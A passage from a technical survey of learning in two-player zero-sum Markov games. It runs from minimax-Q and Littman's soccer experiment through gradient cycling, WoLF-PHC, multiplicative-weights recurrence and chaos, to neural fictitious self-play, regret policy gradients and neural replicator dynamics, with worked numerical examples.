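Littman had no proof in 1994 that minimax-Q's table converges. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* (2019), Littman recalls later finding suitable conditions with Csaba Szepesvári. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the step sizes must shrink at a suitable rate and the players must try every pair of actions in every state infinitely often. The learner controls only its own action in each pair. *Finite-Time Analysis of Minimax Q-Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2023) assumes an opponent who explores and doesn't interfere. A real opponent has no reason to behave this way. Littman concedes that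 one could confine minimax-Q to a small part of the game, leaving it with poor estimates everywhere else.

### The soccer experiment

Littman tested the algorithm on a small soccer game played by two players on a four-by-five grid. On each turn, both players simultaneously choose to move in one of four directions or stand still, and the program executes the moves in random order. A player carrying the ball loses it by moving into the other player. A goal is worth one point, and the discount factor is 0.9. In some positions a defender can block any predictable attacker forever, so the attacker has to randomise, for example between standing still and moving south.

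Littman trained four strategies for a million steps each, two with minimax-Q and two with ordinary Q-learning. For each algorithm, one learner trained against a random player and the other against a copy of itself. Littman then froze each strategy and played it against a random player, a hand-built player, and a "challenger" trained with Q-learning to beat it. The table gives the share of completed games that each strategy won.

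| Strategy | Against random | Against hand-built | Against its challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, trained against random | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q, trained against itself | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning, trained against random | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0.0% |
| Q-learning, trained against itself | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0.0% |

The self-trained Q-learner looks like the best of the four until a challenger is trained against it. Littman found that it had learned by luck a defence that was perfect against the hand-built player. An equilibrium strategy would break even with any challenger. Minimax-Q did not, so it hadn't converged after a million steps either.

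The percentages exaggerate the contrast because they leave out draws. Littman imitated discounting by declaring a draw with probability 0.1 at every step. In 100,000 steps, the self-trained Q-learner lost all 1,200 of its completed games. The self-trained minimax-Q strategy completed 4,400 games, winning about 1,650 and losing about 2,750. The net losses are close, at 1,200 and 1,100, because the Q-learner defended well even though it could not score. Training a Q-learner against a random player produced a much worse strategy, with a net loss of 5,500.

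Some critics asked why the strategies had to be frozen, since a learner that keeps adapting might not need to randomise. Littman replied in 2019 that it is reasonable to want a good strategy that no longer learns. The 1994 paper had already pointed out that an opponent can lead an adaptive learner into a bad habit and then exploit it.

### Nash-DQN

Minimax-Q needs little change to use a neural network instead of a table. *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning* (2019) described Minimax-DQN, which combines minimax-Q with a deep Q-network. Ding, Su and colleagues (2022) built and tested a similar algorithm, Nash-DQN, in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies*. Its network takes in a state and outputs a matrix with one estimate for every pair of actions. To compute a training target, the program solves the matrix game that an older copy of the network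 gives for the next state, then adds the game's discounted value to the payoff. Each stored experience includes both players' actions, so Nash-DQN, like minimax-Q in 1994, has to observe what the opponent does.

Ding and colleagues trained Nash-DQN on five two-player Atari games and a volleyball game, then trained a deep Q-network to exploit the frozen strategy. The exploiter averaged −1.72 points at Pong against the best Nash-DQN strategy and 4.84 against the best one from plain self-play. In Surround, the hardest game, it still scored 1.03 against Nash-DQN. Neural fictitious self-play, which doesn't need to see the opponent's actions, did worse than Nash-DQN in all six games, but the two algorithms differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to that missing information.

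Some of these scores measure the exploiter more than the strategy. The games are symmetric, so a true best response earns at least zero against any strategy. The exploiter's −74.57 in Boxing therefore means that it failed to find a best response, and the real exploitability is unknown. When Ding and colleagues gave the exploiter five times as many episodes, Nash-DQN remained hard to exploit in most of the games they retested, but not in Double Dunk. Nash-DQN also requires a lot of computation, because it has to solve a matrix game every time it acts or learns.

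### Two ways for an independent Q-learner to fail

A Q-learner that can't see its opponent keeps one entry per action, and in a game with a mixed equilibrium it has two separate problems.

The first problem is that it always favours the action with the highest entry, and random exploration does little to produce the right mixture. At Littman's exploration rate of 0.2, a row player in the one-shot example plays its first action either 90% or 10% of the time, depending on which entry is higher. Playing it 90% of the time guarantees only −0.8, and playing it 10% of the time guarantees only −0.7, whereas the equilibrium mixture guarantees 0.2. Individual Q-learning removes this problem by using a softmax.

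The second problem, which researchers call non-stationarity, is that the correct entries keep changing. In the repeated example, if column plays its first action with probability 0.3, the correct entries for row are 0.18 for its first action and 0.80 for its second. If column raises that probability to 0.5, they become 0.67 and 0.33, so row's better action switches from the second to the first. The entries change partly because of the payoffs in the current round and partly because of the value of playing on, which also depends on how column will play later. In a game with many states, a change in the opponent's behaviour in one state therefore alters the correct entries in all the states that lead to it.

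Q-learning's estimates lag behind changes in the opponent's strategy. With a step size of 0.1, an estimate needs about seven updates to move halfway to a new target. If the learner tries an action in only one round out of ten, those updates take about 70 rounds, and the opponent may have changed strategy again by then. If the opponent stopped learning, the learner would face an ordinary one-player problem, and Q-learning would find the best reply.

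### Gradient learners go in circles

A learner that adjusts its probabilities directly can play any mixture, so it faces only the second problem. In the one-shot example, let p be the probability that row plays its first action and q the probability that column does. Row's expected payoff is 5pq − 2p − 2q + 1, which rises with p at the rate 5q − 2. Column's payoff is the negative of row's, so it rises with q at the rate 2 − 5p. A gradient learner changes its probability in proportion to the rate for its own payoff.

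Row's rate is also the difference between the local utilities of its two actions, (3q − 1) − (1 − 2q). Row could therefore estimate the rate from its own payoffs without seeing column, so the cycling that follows is not caused by poor information.

Suppose both probabilities are above 0.4. Column is playing its first action too often, so row raises p. Row is also playing its first action too often from column's point of view, so column lowers q. Once q drops below 0.4, row has to reverse and lower p, and when p in turn drops below 0.4, column starts raising q again. If the changes are continuous, the squared distance from equilibrium, (p − 0.4)² + (q − 0.4)², changes at the rate

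2(p − 0.4)(5q − 2) + 2(q − 0.4)(2 − 5p) = 0

The two terms cancel exactly, so the pair moves in a circle around (0.4, 0.4). If both players start by tossing fair coins, the pair stays 0.141 from equilibrium forever, and p swings between 0.26 and 0.54.

In *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2000) analysed this process for all two-player games with two actions each, zero-sum or not. They called the continuous version infinitesimal gradient ascent and proved that the strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium or, if they don't, the players' average payoffs converge to those of a Nash equilibrium. The example falls under the second case. Row's payoff at any moment is 0.2 + 5(p − 0.4)(q − 0.4), and the product averages to zero over a full circle, so Row's average payoff is 0.2, the value of the game.

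Players circle only when their interests conflict. When both always receive the same payoff, the paths in Singh and colleagues' equations lead away from the centre and end at an equilibrium on the boundary. Play also settles in a zero-sum game with a pure equilibrium, because the boundary stops the players there. If the equilibrium is properly mixed, players who start anywhere else cycle permanently. Those who start far from it move along the boundary for a while and then join the largest circle that fits in the square of possible strategies. In the example, this circle has a radius of 0.4. Row's payoff on it varies between −0.2 and 0.6, and p touches 0 once per lap, when an opponent who recognised the moment could win 1 from row.

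Real learners move in steps, and that makes things worse. A step along the tangent of a circle ends outside the circle. With a step size of 0.1, each simultaneous update multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √1.25, or about 1.118:

| Step | p | q | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.141 |
| 4 | 0.506 | 0.206 | 0.221 |
| 8 | 0.063 | 0.325 | 0.345 |
| 12 | 0.436 | 0.938 | 0.539 |
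| 14 | 0.965 | 0.768 | 0.674 |

The next step would take p to 1.149, so p stops at the boundary, and the pair keeps circling near the edges of the square. Shrinking the steps reduces the outward push. Singh and colleagues suggest a step size of 1/k^(2/3) at step k, among others. The squares of these step sizes have a finite sum, so the total outward push is finite and play approaches the behaviour of the continuous version, but it still doesn't approach equilibrium.

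### Win or learn fast

In *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate*, Bowling and Veloso (2002) proposed that a learner should have two properties. It should be rational, meaning that it learns a best reply if the other players' strategies stop changing, and its own strategy should eventually stop changing too. Minimax-Q has only the second property, since it plays the equilibrium even against a very weak opponent, while Q-learning and gradient ascent have only the first. If every player has both properties, play must end at an equilibrium, because each player ends up making a best reply to fixed strategies.

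They proposed changing the speed of learning according to a principle they called WoLF, for "Win or Learn Fast". A player is winning if its current strategy earns more against the opponent's current strategy than an equilibrium strategy would. The player takes small learning steps while winning and large ones while losing.

In the example, row's advantage over the equilibrium strategy is (p − 0.4)(5q − 2). This is positive when p is above 0.4 and rising, or below 0.4 and falling, so row is winning whenever it is moving away from equilibrium. Taking small steps while winning and large steps while losing therefore makes row move away slowly and return quickly, which turns the circle into an inward spiral. If both players do this and the large step is twice the small one, each lap cuts the distance from equilibrium to a quarter. One such player is enough for convergence, since each lap still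 halves the distance against an ordinary gradient learner.

The proof covers matrix games with two players and two actions, infinitesimal steps, and players who know their own equilibrium strategy and see the opponent's current probabilities. Bowling and Veloso's practical algorithm, WoLF-PHC (for "policy hill-climbing"), needs none of that knowledge. In each state it keeps a table of values for its own actions, its current strategy, and the average of all the strategies it has used there. After each round it does the following:

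1. It updates the value of the action it took, exactly as in Q-learning.
2. It adds its current strategy to the average.
3. It works out what the current strategy and the average strategy would each earn according to the table.
4. It shifts some probability to the action with the highest value, using the small step if the current strategy earns more than the average one and the large step otherwise.

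Row uses its average strategy in place of the unknown equilibrium, by analogy with fictitious play. Suppose row's table gives 0.5 for its first action and 0 for its second, and row plays the first with probability 0.6 now and 0.4 on average. The current strategy would earn 0.3 and the average one 0.2, so row judges that it is winning and takes the small step. The method uses only the state and row's own actions and payoffs.

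In matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, two copies of WoLF-PHC spiralled towards the equilibrium over a million rounds. With a fixed step size, they circled it with no sign of converging. Bowling and Veloso also repeated Littman's soccer experiment, using a large step size four times the small one. Because a cycling learner can pass close to equilibrium by chance, they kept training for another 250,000 steps after the first million. They tested the strategy every 50,000 steps against a newly trained challenger and counted only the worst result. Over fifty runs, WoLF-PHC did better against its challengers than fixed-step learners using either step size, so the gain came from changing the step at the right time. Doubling its training improved WoLF-PHC further, while the fixed-step learners barely improved even with three times the training.

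This is encouraging but only experimental evidence for learning from one's own payoffs alone. Bowling and Veloso set the step sizes by hand, and their theorem doesn't extend to games with more actions or changing states. The average strategy is also an unreliable reference point early on, when it mostly reflects bad play.

### A quantity that never changes

*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) showed that circling extends beyond gradient ascent and two-action games to the whole family of "follow the regularised leader" methods. In these methods, each player adds up what each of its actions would have earned over all past play. It then picks the strategy that maximises the expected total minus a penalty, which keeps the strategy from becoming pure too soon. If the penalty is negative entropy, the strategy is a softmax of the totals,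 and the method is usually called multiplicative weights. A squared penalty gives a method that behaves like gradient ascent as long as every action keeps some probability.

Their theorem concerns continuous play in two-player zero-sum games that have an interior equilibrium, one in which every action has positive probability. From almost every starting point, the strategies return infinitely often to points arbitrarily close to where they began, a property called Poincaré recurrence. This holds even if the two players use different penalties.

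The proof rests on a quantity that stays constant, and the example is small enough to derive it. Under multiplicative weights, the probabilities change at these rates:

- p changes at p(1 − p)(5q − 2)
- q changes at q(1 − q)(2 − 5p)

We can measure row's distance from equilibrium by −0.4 ln p − 0.6 ln(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.4. Its time derivative is (p − 0.4)/(p(1 − p)) times the rate of change of p, which equals (p − 0.4)(5q − 2). The same calculation for column gives (q − 0.4)(2 − 5p). These two derivatives add up to zero, so the sum of the two distances never changes.

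Row's term is the same expression WoLF uses to determine whether a player is winning. Under any method in this family, a player drifts away from equilibrium at a rate equal to its advantage over the equilibrium strategy. In a zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, the two players' advantages sum to zero, so whenever one player moves closer to equilibrium, the other moves away by the same amount.

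For two players who start by playing each action with probability 0.5, the sum stays at 1.386. They can never reach the equilibrium, because only there does the sum equal its minimum of 1.346. Row's probability swings between about 0.27 and 0.54, close to the range for the gradient learners.

When each player has two actions, the constant alone forces play into a closed loop. In larger games it only keeps play within bounds, so Mertikopoulos and colleagues also show that the dynamics preserve volume. For each player, they track the differences between the actions' totals. The rate at which row's differences change depends on column's strategy but not on row's own, and the same holds for column. A small region of starting points may therefore stretch and bend as it moves, but its volume stays the same. If nearby starting points all converged to the equilibrium, the region would have to shrink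 to a point, which constant volume rules out.

If the game has no interior equilibrium, the players gradually abandon the actions that no equilibrium uses and then cycle among the rest. Their strategies are guaranteed to converge only when the game's only equilibrium is pure.

This is consistent with the results on averages. Mertikopoulos and colleagues also prove that each player's regret per unit of time is at most a constant divided by the time elapsed, a faster rate than any general guarantee for play in rounds. The average strategies therefore approach equilibrium quickly while the actual strategies keep cycling.

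Smoothed fictitious play looks almost identical to multiplicative weights, but it converges to a Nash distribution because it applies the softmax, at a fixed temperature, to average utilities instead of totals. In an average, each new round reduces the weight of all earlier rounds, which steadily shrinks the cloud of starting points. The cloud doesn't shrink under multiplicative weights because a total keeps every past payoff at full weight.

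### Divergence and chaos

Multiplicative weights also spirals outwards when play proceeds in rounds. Bailey and Piliouras (2018) proved in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* that when the equilibrium is interior, the strategies move away from it and towards the boundary. In the example, with a step size of 0.1, the distance from equilibrium grows by about 0.7% per round at first. Growth is much slower than the 11.8% under gradient ascent because the factors p(1 − p) and q(1 − q) make the changes in probability smaller. Near the boundary, each player spends long runs on an almost pure strategy before switching, much as in fictitious play.

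Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, looked at the same process through the players' running totals. In continuous time a cloud of starting points keeps its volume, but in rounds the volume grows. For the example, one round with step size η multiplies the cloud's area by

1 + 25η² p(1 − p) q(1 − q)

Near equilibrium, with η = 0.1, the area grows by 1.44% per round and doubles about every 48 rounds. Cheung and Piliouras proved that the players' totals are chaotic in the technical sense that the range of totals reachable from almost identical starting points grows exponentially. The result holds for the whole regularised family and also when step sizes decrease slowly.

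The strategy a program ends up with therefore depends on when training stops. The strategy at round 10,000 may be almost pure and easy to beat, and the one at round 10,050 may be easy to beat in the opposite way.

### What the impossibility theorem covers

In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) considered players whose strategies change continuously and deterministically. Each player's rate of change may depend on everyone's current strategies and on its own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. They proved that no such rule converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game. The counterexamples are close variants of a single game with three players and two actions each.

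The theorem is about a single rule that has to work for games in general. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player's own payoffs determine the opponent's, so forbidding the use of the opponent's payoffs rules out nothing. Rules that converge do exist there. Gradient ascent with the WoLF principle is one for two-action games, and Leslie and Collins's payoff-only learner with a falling temperature reaches an exact equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum matrix game. (That learner also relies on random play and keeps a memory of past payoffs, both of which lie outside Hart and Mas-Colell's assumptions.)

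The recurrence theorem is also narrow, because it requires the two players' advantages to cancel exactly. Adding a small entropy bonus to both players' payoffs breaks this cancellation and turns the cycles into inward spirals.

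## 2015 to 2023: neural networks that store past strategies or past utilities

An entropy bonus is one remedy for cycling, but an older one is to let the strategies cycle and play their average. A program that uses a table can maintain this average with one small update per entry, but a neural network has no separate entry for each state. Between 2015 and 2023, some researchers addressed this by training a network to reproduce the player's past strategies. Others stored past utilities, from which a rule such as the softmax produces the current strategy.

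### Why a network is hard to average

Suppose row's table records an average probability of 0.40 for its first action after 99 rounds. If row plays that action with probability 0.90 in the hundredth round, the average becomes 0.405, and the entries for all other states don't change. In a network, each weight affects the strategy in many states, so a program can't adjust one probability without changing others.

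Averaging the weights of successive networks doesn't work either. For example, a network with a single weight w might play the first action with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). A weight of 0 gives a probability of 0.5 and a weight of 4.6 gives 0.99. The average of those probabilities is 0.745, but the average weight, 2.3, gives 0.909.

Averaging weights is even less reliable in networks with hidden units, because networks with different weights can compute the same function. For example, a network can have two hidden units that each output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If the first unit has input and output weights of 1 and the second has input and output weights of −1, the network's output equals its input. Swapping the two units doesn't change the output, but averaging the original weights with the swapped ones sets them all to 0, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input.

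Averaging strategies is harder in games with several steps, whether or not networks are used. Suppose a player first chooses whether to continue or stop, and after continuing chooses left or right. Strategy A continues 90% of the time and then goes left. Strategy B continues 10% of the time and then goes right. A player who tosses a coin before each game to decide which strategy to follow will reach the second step in about 50 games out of 100, 45 of them under A and 5 under B, and so will go left in 90% of those games. Averaging the two strategies state by state would give 50%. The correct figure is 90%, because the theorems about average play concern mixtures of whole strategies.

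Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015), in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, give the general rule. To mix strategy π with weight λ₁ and strategy β with weight λ₂, the player's probabilities at information set u should be

μ(u) = [ λ₁ x_π(u) π(u) + λ₂ x_β(u) β(u) ] / [ λ₁ x_π(u) + λ₂ x_β(u) ]

Here x_π(u) is the product of the probabilities that π assigns to the player's own actions on the way to u. In the example these products are 0.9 and 0.1, which gives 90% again. The opponent's probabilities don't appear in the formula, so a player can compute the mixture without knowing anything about the opponent.

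The rule relies on perfect recall, meaning that an information set reflects everything the player has seen and done so far. Poker has this property, but the states of Shapley's games usually don't. In the repeated example, suppose row tosses a coin before each game to decide whether to play its first action in every round or its second. Against a column player who always plays its first action, these two strategies earn 2 and −2, an average of 0. Row would also average 0 against this opponent by playing its first action with probability 1/3 in every round. Against a column player who always plays its second action, the two strategies earn −2 and 2, and row would need a probability of 1/2 to match their average. No single probability therefore reproduces the mixture against both opponents. Row can still play the mixture exactly by drawing one of the two strategies at the start and keeping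 to it until the game ends.

### Fictitious self-play

The original form of fictitious play treats every complete plan for a game as a separate action. A game with 20 two-way decisions has over a million such plans but only 20 probabilities to set. Heinrich and colleagues used the mixing rule to run fictitious play directly on these probabilities. In each iteration, their exact version computes a best reply to the opponent's average strategy and mixes it into the player's own average.

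The exact version must go through the entire game in every iteration. Fictitious self-play, their sampling version, instead learns both the best reply and the average strategy from played games. As long as the opponent keeps to its average strategy, the player faces an ordinary one-player problem, so Q-learning can approximate the best reply. To learn its own average strategy, the player records its states and actions and uses supervised learning to fit a model that predicts the action from the state. Recording whole games produces the right weights automatically. In the two-step example, the records from the second step would contain 45 lefts and 5 rights.

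Leslie and Collins's generalised weakened fictitious play provides the theory behind this. It allows imperfect replies as long as their errors vanish over time. A learner doesn't have to start afresh each time the opponent's average strategy changes. Heinrich and colleagues prove that a reply within ε of the best stays within ε + α(R − ε) after the average strategies move by a step α, where R is the range of possible payoffs. With ε = 0.1, α = 0.01 and R = 3, the reply falls short of the best by at most 0.129 after the step. They suggest that limited learning between steps is therefore enough, but don't prove it for any particular learner.

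### Neural fictitious self-play

Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, replaced both learners with neural networks. Each player in neural fictitious self-play, or NFSP, has a best-response network that estimates action values and an average-strategy network that outputs probabilities. It also has a separate memory for training each of them. A game proceeds as follows:

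1. Before the game starts, the player picks the best-response network with probability η and the average-strategy network otherwise, and uses it for the whole game.
2. After each move, it stores its state, its action, its payoff and its next state in the first memory.
3. If it is using the best-response network, it also stores its state and action in the second memory.
4. It trains the best-response network on the first memory, exactly as a deep Q-network, and trains the average-strategy network to predict the actions in the second.

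The first of the two memories holds only recent experience, because the best-response network should be trained against the opponent's current play. The opponent mostly plays its average strategy, which changes slowly. The second memory has to give equal weight to the player's whole history, so it uses reservoir sampling. Once a memory with room for M records is full, the nth record enters with probability M/n and replaces one chosen at random. Every record so far is then equally likely to be in the memory. With room for 2 million records and 20 million produced, each record has a 10% chance of being stored.

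Heinrich and Silver call η the anticipatory parameter. Players mix their average strategies with best responses because using only the average would generate no new best responses to add to it, while using only best responses would leave each player replying to the other's latest strategy rather than its average. Heinrich and Silver set η to 0.1, so each player learns to reply to the opponent's average strategy shifted a tenth of the way towards its latest best response. This shifted strategy serves as a short-term forecast of the average, and earlier work on fictitious play had found that replying to such a forecast can make play more stable.

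Neither memory contains the opponent's strategy or a separate record of its actions. A player could run the whole procedure without knowing it has an opponent, but there is no evidence that it would reach an equilibrium unless the opponent were learning in a similar way.

### Leduc poker and Texas hold'em

Heinrich and Silver tested NFSP mainly on Leduc poker, a small game with six cards in three ranks. Each player puts in one chip and receives a private card, and a shared card appears between two rounds of betting. NFSP reached an exploitability of 0.06 chips per hand. The exact version of extensive-form fictitious play typically needs about 1,000 passes through the whole game to do as well. Larger networks did better.

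The strategies diverged when Heinrich and Silver replaced the reservoir with a sliding window of recent records, and progress stalled when they set η to 0.5. The method tolerates inaccurate best replies better. When they added random noise to the replies in the exact version, it did worse but kept improving at every noise level they tried.

Heinrich and Silver also trained plain deep Q-networks against each other, with an extra network that passively recorded each one's average behaviour. They tried twelve combinations of settings and kept the best. The greedy strategy was highly exploitable, as expected of a deterministic strategy in poker. The recorded average did not approach equilibrium either, which is more surprising, since fictitious players also choose pure best replies and only their averages converge. They attribute this to the training data, because two greedy players produce highly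 correlated games that cover few situations, whereas NFSP players mostly play their slowly changing average strategies.

In limit Texas hold'em, a full-sized poker game, a deterministic version of NFSP that always took the average network's most probable action lost to the top three programs from a 2014 competition. It lost by 14 to 52 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand, whereas a player who always folds loses 750 thousandths. In tests during training against one of the three programs, the mixed strategy lost about 50 thousandths per hand and the deterministic version only about 20. Removing the randomness can easily help against opponents that aren't trying to exploit the player, so these matches are weak evidence of how far NFSP was from equilibrium.

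NFSP (2016) was the first deep reinforcement learning method known to approach an equilibrium through self-play. Researchers have since used it as a baseline, including in a large 2025 comparison with policy gradient methods. Work on storing strategies continues. For example, DiffFP (2025) applies fictitious play to games with continuous actions, such as racing, and learns the best response with a diffusion model.

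### Storing utilities instead

A player who stores what its actions have earned can compute a strategy from the record. Multiplicative weights, also known as exponential weights or Hedge, does this with a softmax of summed utilities. After n rounds the strategy is

π(a) ∝ exp( η [ u₁(a) + u₂(a) + … + uₙ(a) ] )

Here η is a step size and has nothing to do with NFSP's anticipatory parameter.

The player doesn't have to store the sum separately, because its current strategy already contains it. Suppose the player chooses its next strategy by maximising expected utility minus a penalty for departing from the old one:

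Σ π(a) u(a) − (1/η) KL(π, π_old), where KL(π, π_old) = Σ π(a) ln [ π(a) / π_old(a) ]

The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The solution is to multiply each old probability by exp(η u(a)) and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. Repeating this update from a uniform distribution gives exactly the exponential-weights formula.

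In the one-shot example with η = 1, row starts by playing its first action with probability 0.5. If column plays its first action half the time, row's actions earn 0.5 and 0, and the update raises the probability of row's first action to 0.622. If column then plays its first action 20% of the time, row's actions earn −0.4 and 0.6, and the probability falls to 0.378. A softmax of the actions' total earnings, 0.1 and 0.6, also gives 0.378, but the update only required storing row's latest strategy.

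*Leverage the Average* (Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues, 2020) studies the same effect in one-player reinforcement learning. Many successful deep learning methods penalise KL divergence from the previous strategy, and the paper proves that this implicitly averages the successive estimates of action values. Its bound on the final error grows in proportion to the horizon, 1/(1 − γ), instead of its square, so at a discount of 0.99 the factor is 100 instead of 10,000. The result covers a single learner, so it doesn't show that the penalty leads two players to an equilibrium.

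A network may be unable to represent the updated strategy exactly. *Generalized Munchausen Reinforcement Learning using Tsallis KL Divergence* (2023) describes how an earlier method, Munchausen value iteration, avoids this problem. The program adds ατ ln π(a) to the payoff of each action it takes, where π(a) is the action's current probability, τ is a temperature and α lies between 0 and 1. The network's action values then incorporate the previous strategy, so an ordinary softmax at temperature τ has the same effect as applying the penalty. Older estimates count less because α is below 1. At α = 0.9, an estimate from ten updates ago counts about a third as much as the newest.

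Even if a network stores summed utilities perfectly, the player's strategy will cycle as it does under exponential weights, so the player still needs to average its strategies or add an entropy term.

### Regret policy gradients

The strongest poker programs of the 2010s used counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which runs a separate regret-minimising learner at every information set. For each action, the learner records the regret, which is how much more the player would have earned by taking that action there, weighted by the probability that the cards and the opponent's play lead to that point. It then plays each action with probability proportional to that action's accumulated regret, treating negative totals as zero, so accumulated regrets of 3, 1 and −2 give probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The average strategy converges to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games with perfect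 recall.

*Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments* (Srinivasan, Lanctot and colleagues, 2018) connects CFR to policy gradient methods, which adjust a network's weights in the direction that raises expected payoff. One network, the critic, estimates the value q(s, a) of each action a in state s, and another, the actor, outputs the strategy π. An action's advantage is its value minus the strategy's average value, q(s, a) − Σ π(s, b) q(s, b). Srinivasan and colleagues show that advantages equal CFR's immediate regrets, except that CFR weights each regret by how likely the other players are to bring the game to s.

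Their regret policy gradient changes the actor's weights so as to reduce the sum of the positive advantages:

Σ_a max( 0, q(s, a) − Σ_b π(s, b) q(s, b) )

If the row player plays both actions equally often and they earn 0.5 and 0, their advantages are 0.25 and −0.25, and the sum of the positive advantages is 0.25. Raising the probability of the first action lowers this sum.

This connection to regret is weaker than it appears, because CFR adds up regrets over time and then sets negative totals to zero, whereas this method sets negative regrets to zero in every round. If an action's regret alternates between 1 and −1, CFR's total keeps returning to zero, while the sum of positive parts grows without limit. The update also keeps no running total of past utilities. In the revised version of the paper, the bound on total regret includes a term that can grow linearly with the number of iterations,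 and Srinivasan and colleagues say none of their variants is guaranteed to converge.

In experiments on two-player Leduc poker, the regret policy gradient and a standard policy gradient using action values did about as well as NFSP in the long run, although NFSP improved faster at first. Both gradient methods clearly beat A2C, a common actor-critic method. The comparison favours NFSP in one respect, because Srinivasan and colleagues measured NFSP's average strategy but the gradient methods' current strategies. The gradient methods also used an entropy bonus in training, so the results don't show that regret alone prevented cycling.

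None of these methods got very close to equilibrium. *OpenSpiel* (2019) introduced a widely used library of games and algorithms, and includes Leduc results for NFSP and several policy gradient methods. The lowest exploitability in any run was about 0.2. Even halved to allow for a different definition of exploitability, this is well above the 0.06 reported in 2016.

### Neural replicator dynamics

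Policy gradient methods usually apply a softmax to the network's raw scores, known as logits. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, found that this makes them slow to return to an action they have abandoned. With a table, one state and a known utility for every action, the standard policy gradient changes the logit y(a) as follows:

y(a) ← y(a) + η π(a) [ u(a) − ū ]

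Here ū is the average utility of the current strategy. An action with probability 0.01 gets only a hundredth of the change that its advantage would otherwise produce. Neural replicator dynamics, or NeuRD, drops the factor π(a):

y(a) ← y(a) + η [ u(a) − ū ]

The logits now add up past utilities, with the same ū subtracted from every logit in each round. Subtracting the same amount from every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so the strategy is exactly that of exponential weights.

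Suppose row plays its first action with probability 0.01 and column switches to always playing its own first action. Row's first action now earns 2 and its second earns −1. With a step size of 0.1, NeuRD brings row's probability back above one half in 16 rounds, while the standard policy gradient takes about 180.

Hennes and colleagues demonstrate the problem in matching pennies. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest, and the learner sees what each of its actions would have earned. Exponential weights has nearly constant regret, while the policy gradient's regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. Adding a third action that always loses makes the policy gradient's regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

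With a neural network, NeuRD changes the network's weights so that each logit rises or falls in proportion to the critic's estimate of that action's advantage. NeuRD then no longer matches exponential weights exactly, because updating the network for one state also changes the logits in others. The logits can also grow without limit, so NeuRD stops changing them beyond a threshold.

Hennes and colleagues considered the average of a network's strategies too complex to maintain, so in their network experiments they added an entropy term to the action values to make the current strategy converge. They compared NeuRD with the policy gradient in Leduc poker, the smaller Kuhn poker, and Goofspiel, a game of simultaneous bids, with 40 random starting networks each. To make adaptation harder, they reversed the sign of all payoffs every 330,000 iterations. NeuRD ended with a smaller Nash gap in all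 three games and depended less on the strength of the entropy term. This is good evidence for dropping the factor π(a), since the two methods otherwise differed very little, but the entropy term also contributed to the convergence.

The factor π(a) is useful when a player sees only the payoff of the action it took, because the player must then divide by π(a), as in Exp3. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*, point out that this division cancels the factor in the standard policy gradient but remains in NeuRD, which makes NeuRD's updates noisier. They limit this correction, which reduces the noise but adds some bias. Hennes and colleagues' algorithm avoids the division by using the critic's estimates for all actions, including those the player didn't take, so it relies on their accuracy.

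### Local no-regret learning

CFR needs games that end and players with perfect recall. Kash, Sullins and Hofmann (2019), in *Combining No-regret and Q-learning*, wanted a similar method for games whose states recur, as Shapley's do. Their local no-regret learning places a copy of a regret-minimising algorithm, such as exponential weights, in every state. In each iteration it feeds the algorithm the current action values as utilities and then updates those values:

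Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next state under the current strategy)

Q-learning would use the value of the best action in the next state. Kash and colleagues prove that, with one player, the average of the Q tables still converges to the correct values. If the strategy in the next state has almost no regret, its average payoff is close to that of the best single action there, so the average table nearly satisfies Q-learning's equation.

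The proof fails when another learner affects which state comes next. Kash and colleagues describe a state where one action yields a reward of 1 in odd rounds and 0 in even rounds, and the other does the reverse. Both actions average 1/2, and choosing between them at random has no regret. But if a certain earlier state leads to this one only in odd rounds, the first action always yields 1 after that transition, so 1/2 is the wrong value to pass back to the earlier state, even though it is the correct average over all rounds.

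Their main experiment used a game that isn't zero-sum. It has two states, one player chooses in each, and its only stationary equilibrium is mixed. Action values don't determine the right probabilities, for the same reason that equal averages don't determine how row should mix. The average strategies converged with all six regret-minimising algorithms they tried, but only two algorithms found the equilibrium probability of 2/3. With those two, the current strategies converged as well. One was an "optimistic" version of exponential weights, which counts the latest utility more than once as a forecast of the next. Counting it four times was enough in this game, but counting it twice, as the theory for matrix games prescribes, was not.

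In Littman's zero-sum soccer game, all six algorithms reached approximately equilibrium payoffs on average. This doesn't show that they learned equilibrium strategies, because Singh and colleagues' circling players also average the value of the game without ever playing the equilibrium. Only a test against a best-responding opponent would distinguish the two cases.

Of the methods in this period, the one by Kash and colleagues comes closest to keeping an averaged utility history in a simultaneous-move stochastic game. Their experiments use tables, so they don't show how the method would behave with a neural network.

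### Networks trained on stored regrets

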